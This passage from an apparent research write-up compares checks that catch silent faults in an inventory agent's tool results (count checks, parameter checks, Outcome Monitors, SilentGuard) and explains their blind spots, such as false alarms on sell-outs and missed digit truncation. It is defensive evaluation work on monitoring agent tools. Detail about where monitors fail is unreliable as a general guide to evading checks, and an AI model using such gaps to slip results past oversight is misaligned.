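| MemToC training | Nothing | The two successful models follow it about as often as before, or more often |
| Count check | The service didn't answer the query as sent | Accepts it, unless the data changes during the check |
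| Parameter check | The request uses an undocumented name | Accepts it, if the list of names is up to date |
| Outcome Monitors | Which rule the result breaks | Warns if it breaks a rule |
| Verification-first monitor | The type of a visible error | Accepts it if the answer matches the tool results |

Learned rules are the most likely to flag a real change as a fault. If every past stock count was above zero, the program can learn that stock is always positive. The agent then gets a warning about a correct result the first time a product sells out. A new order status would cause the same problem. Because Outcome Monitors leave the value visible, the agent can still accept it. A harness that withheld every value that broke a learned rule would hide the sell-out from the agent when it needed to reorder.

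The count check compares several answers from about the same moment rather than today's answer with yesterday's, so a large overnight shipment doesn't affect it. A sale between two of its queries can, however. Dip and colleagues found that the relation held for all 25 live queries they tried, but that is too few to estimate how often such sales would break it in a busy warehouse.

However, the count check wouldn't identify the cause of the inventory agent's 50. Suppose the harness asks for the stock at the first site, the stock at the other nine, and the total. If 50 units really remain, spread evenly, the tool returns 5, 45 and 50. If the tool drops the last digit of every number, the true values of 50, 450 and 500 also come back as 5, 45 and 50. If the tool now covers only the first site, it returns 50, 0 and 50. The first two numbers add up to the total in all three cases, so SilentGuard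 would release the result. Only the last case gives any sign of its cause, because nine sites that held 450 units yesterday now appear empty, and the agent would have to notice that itself.
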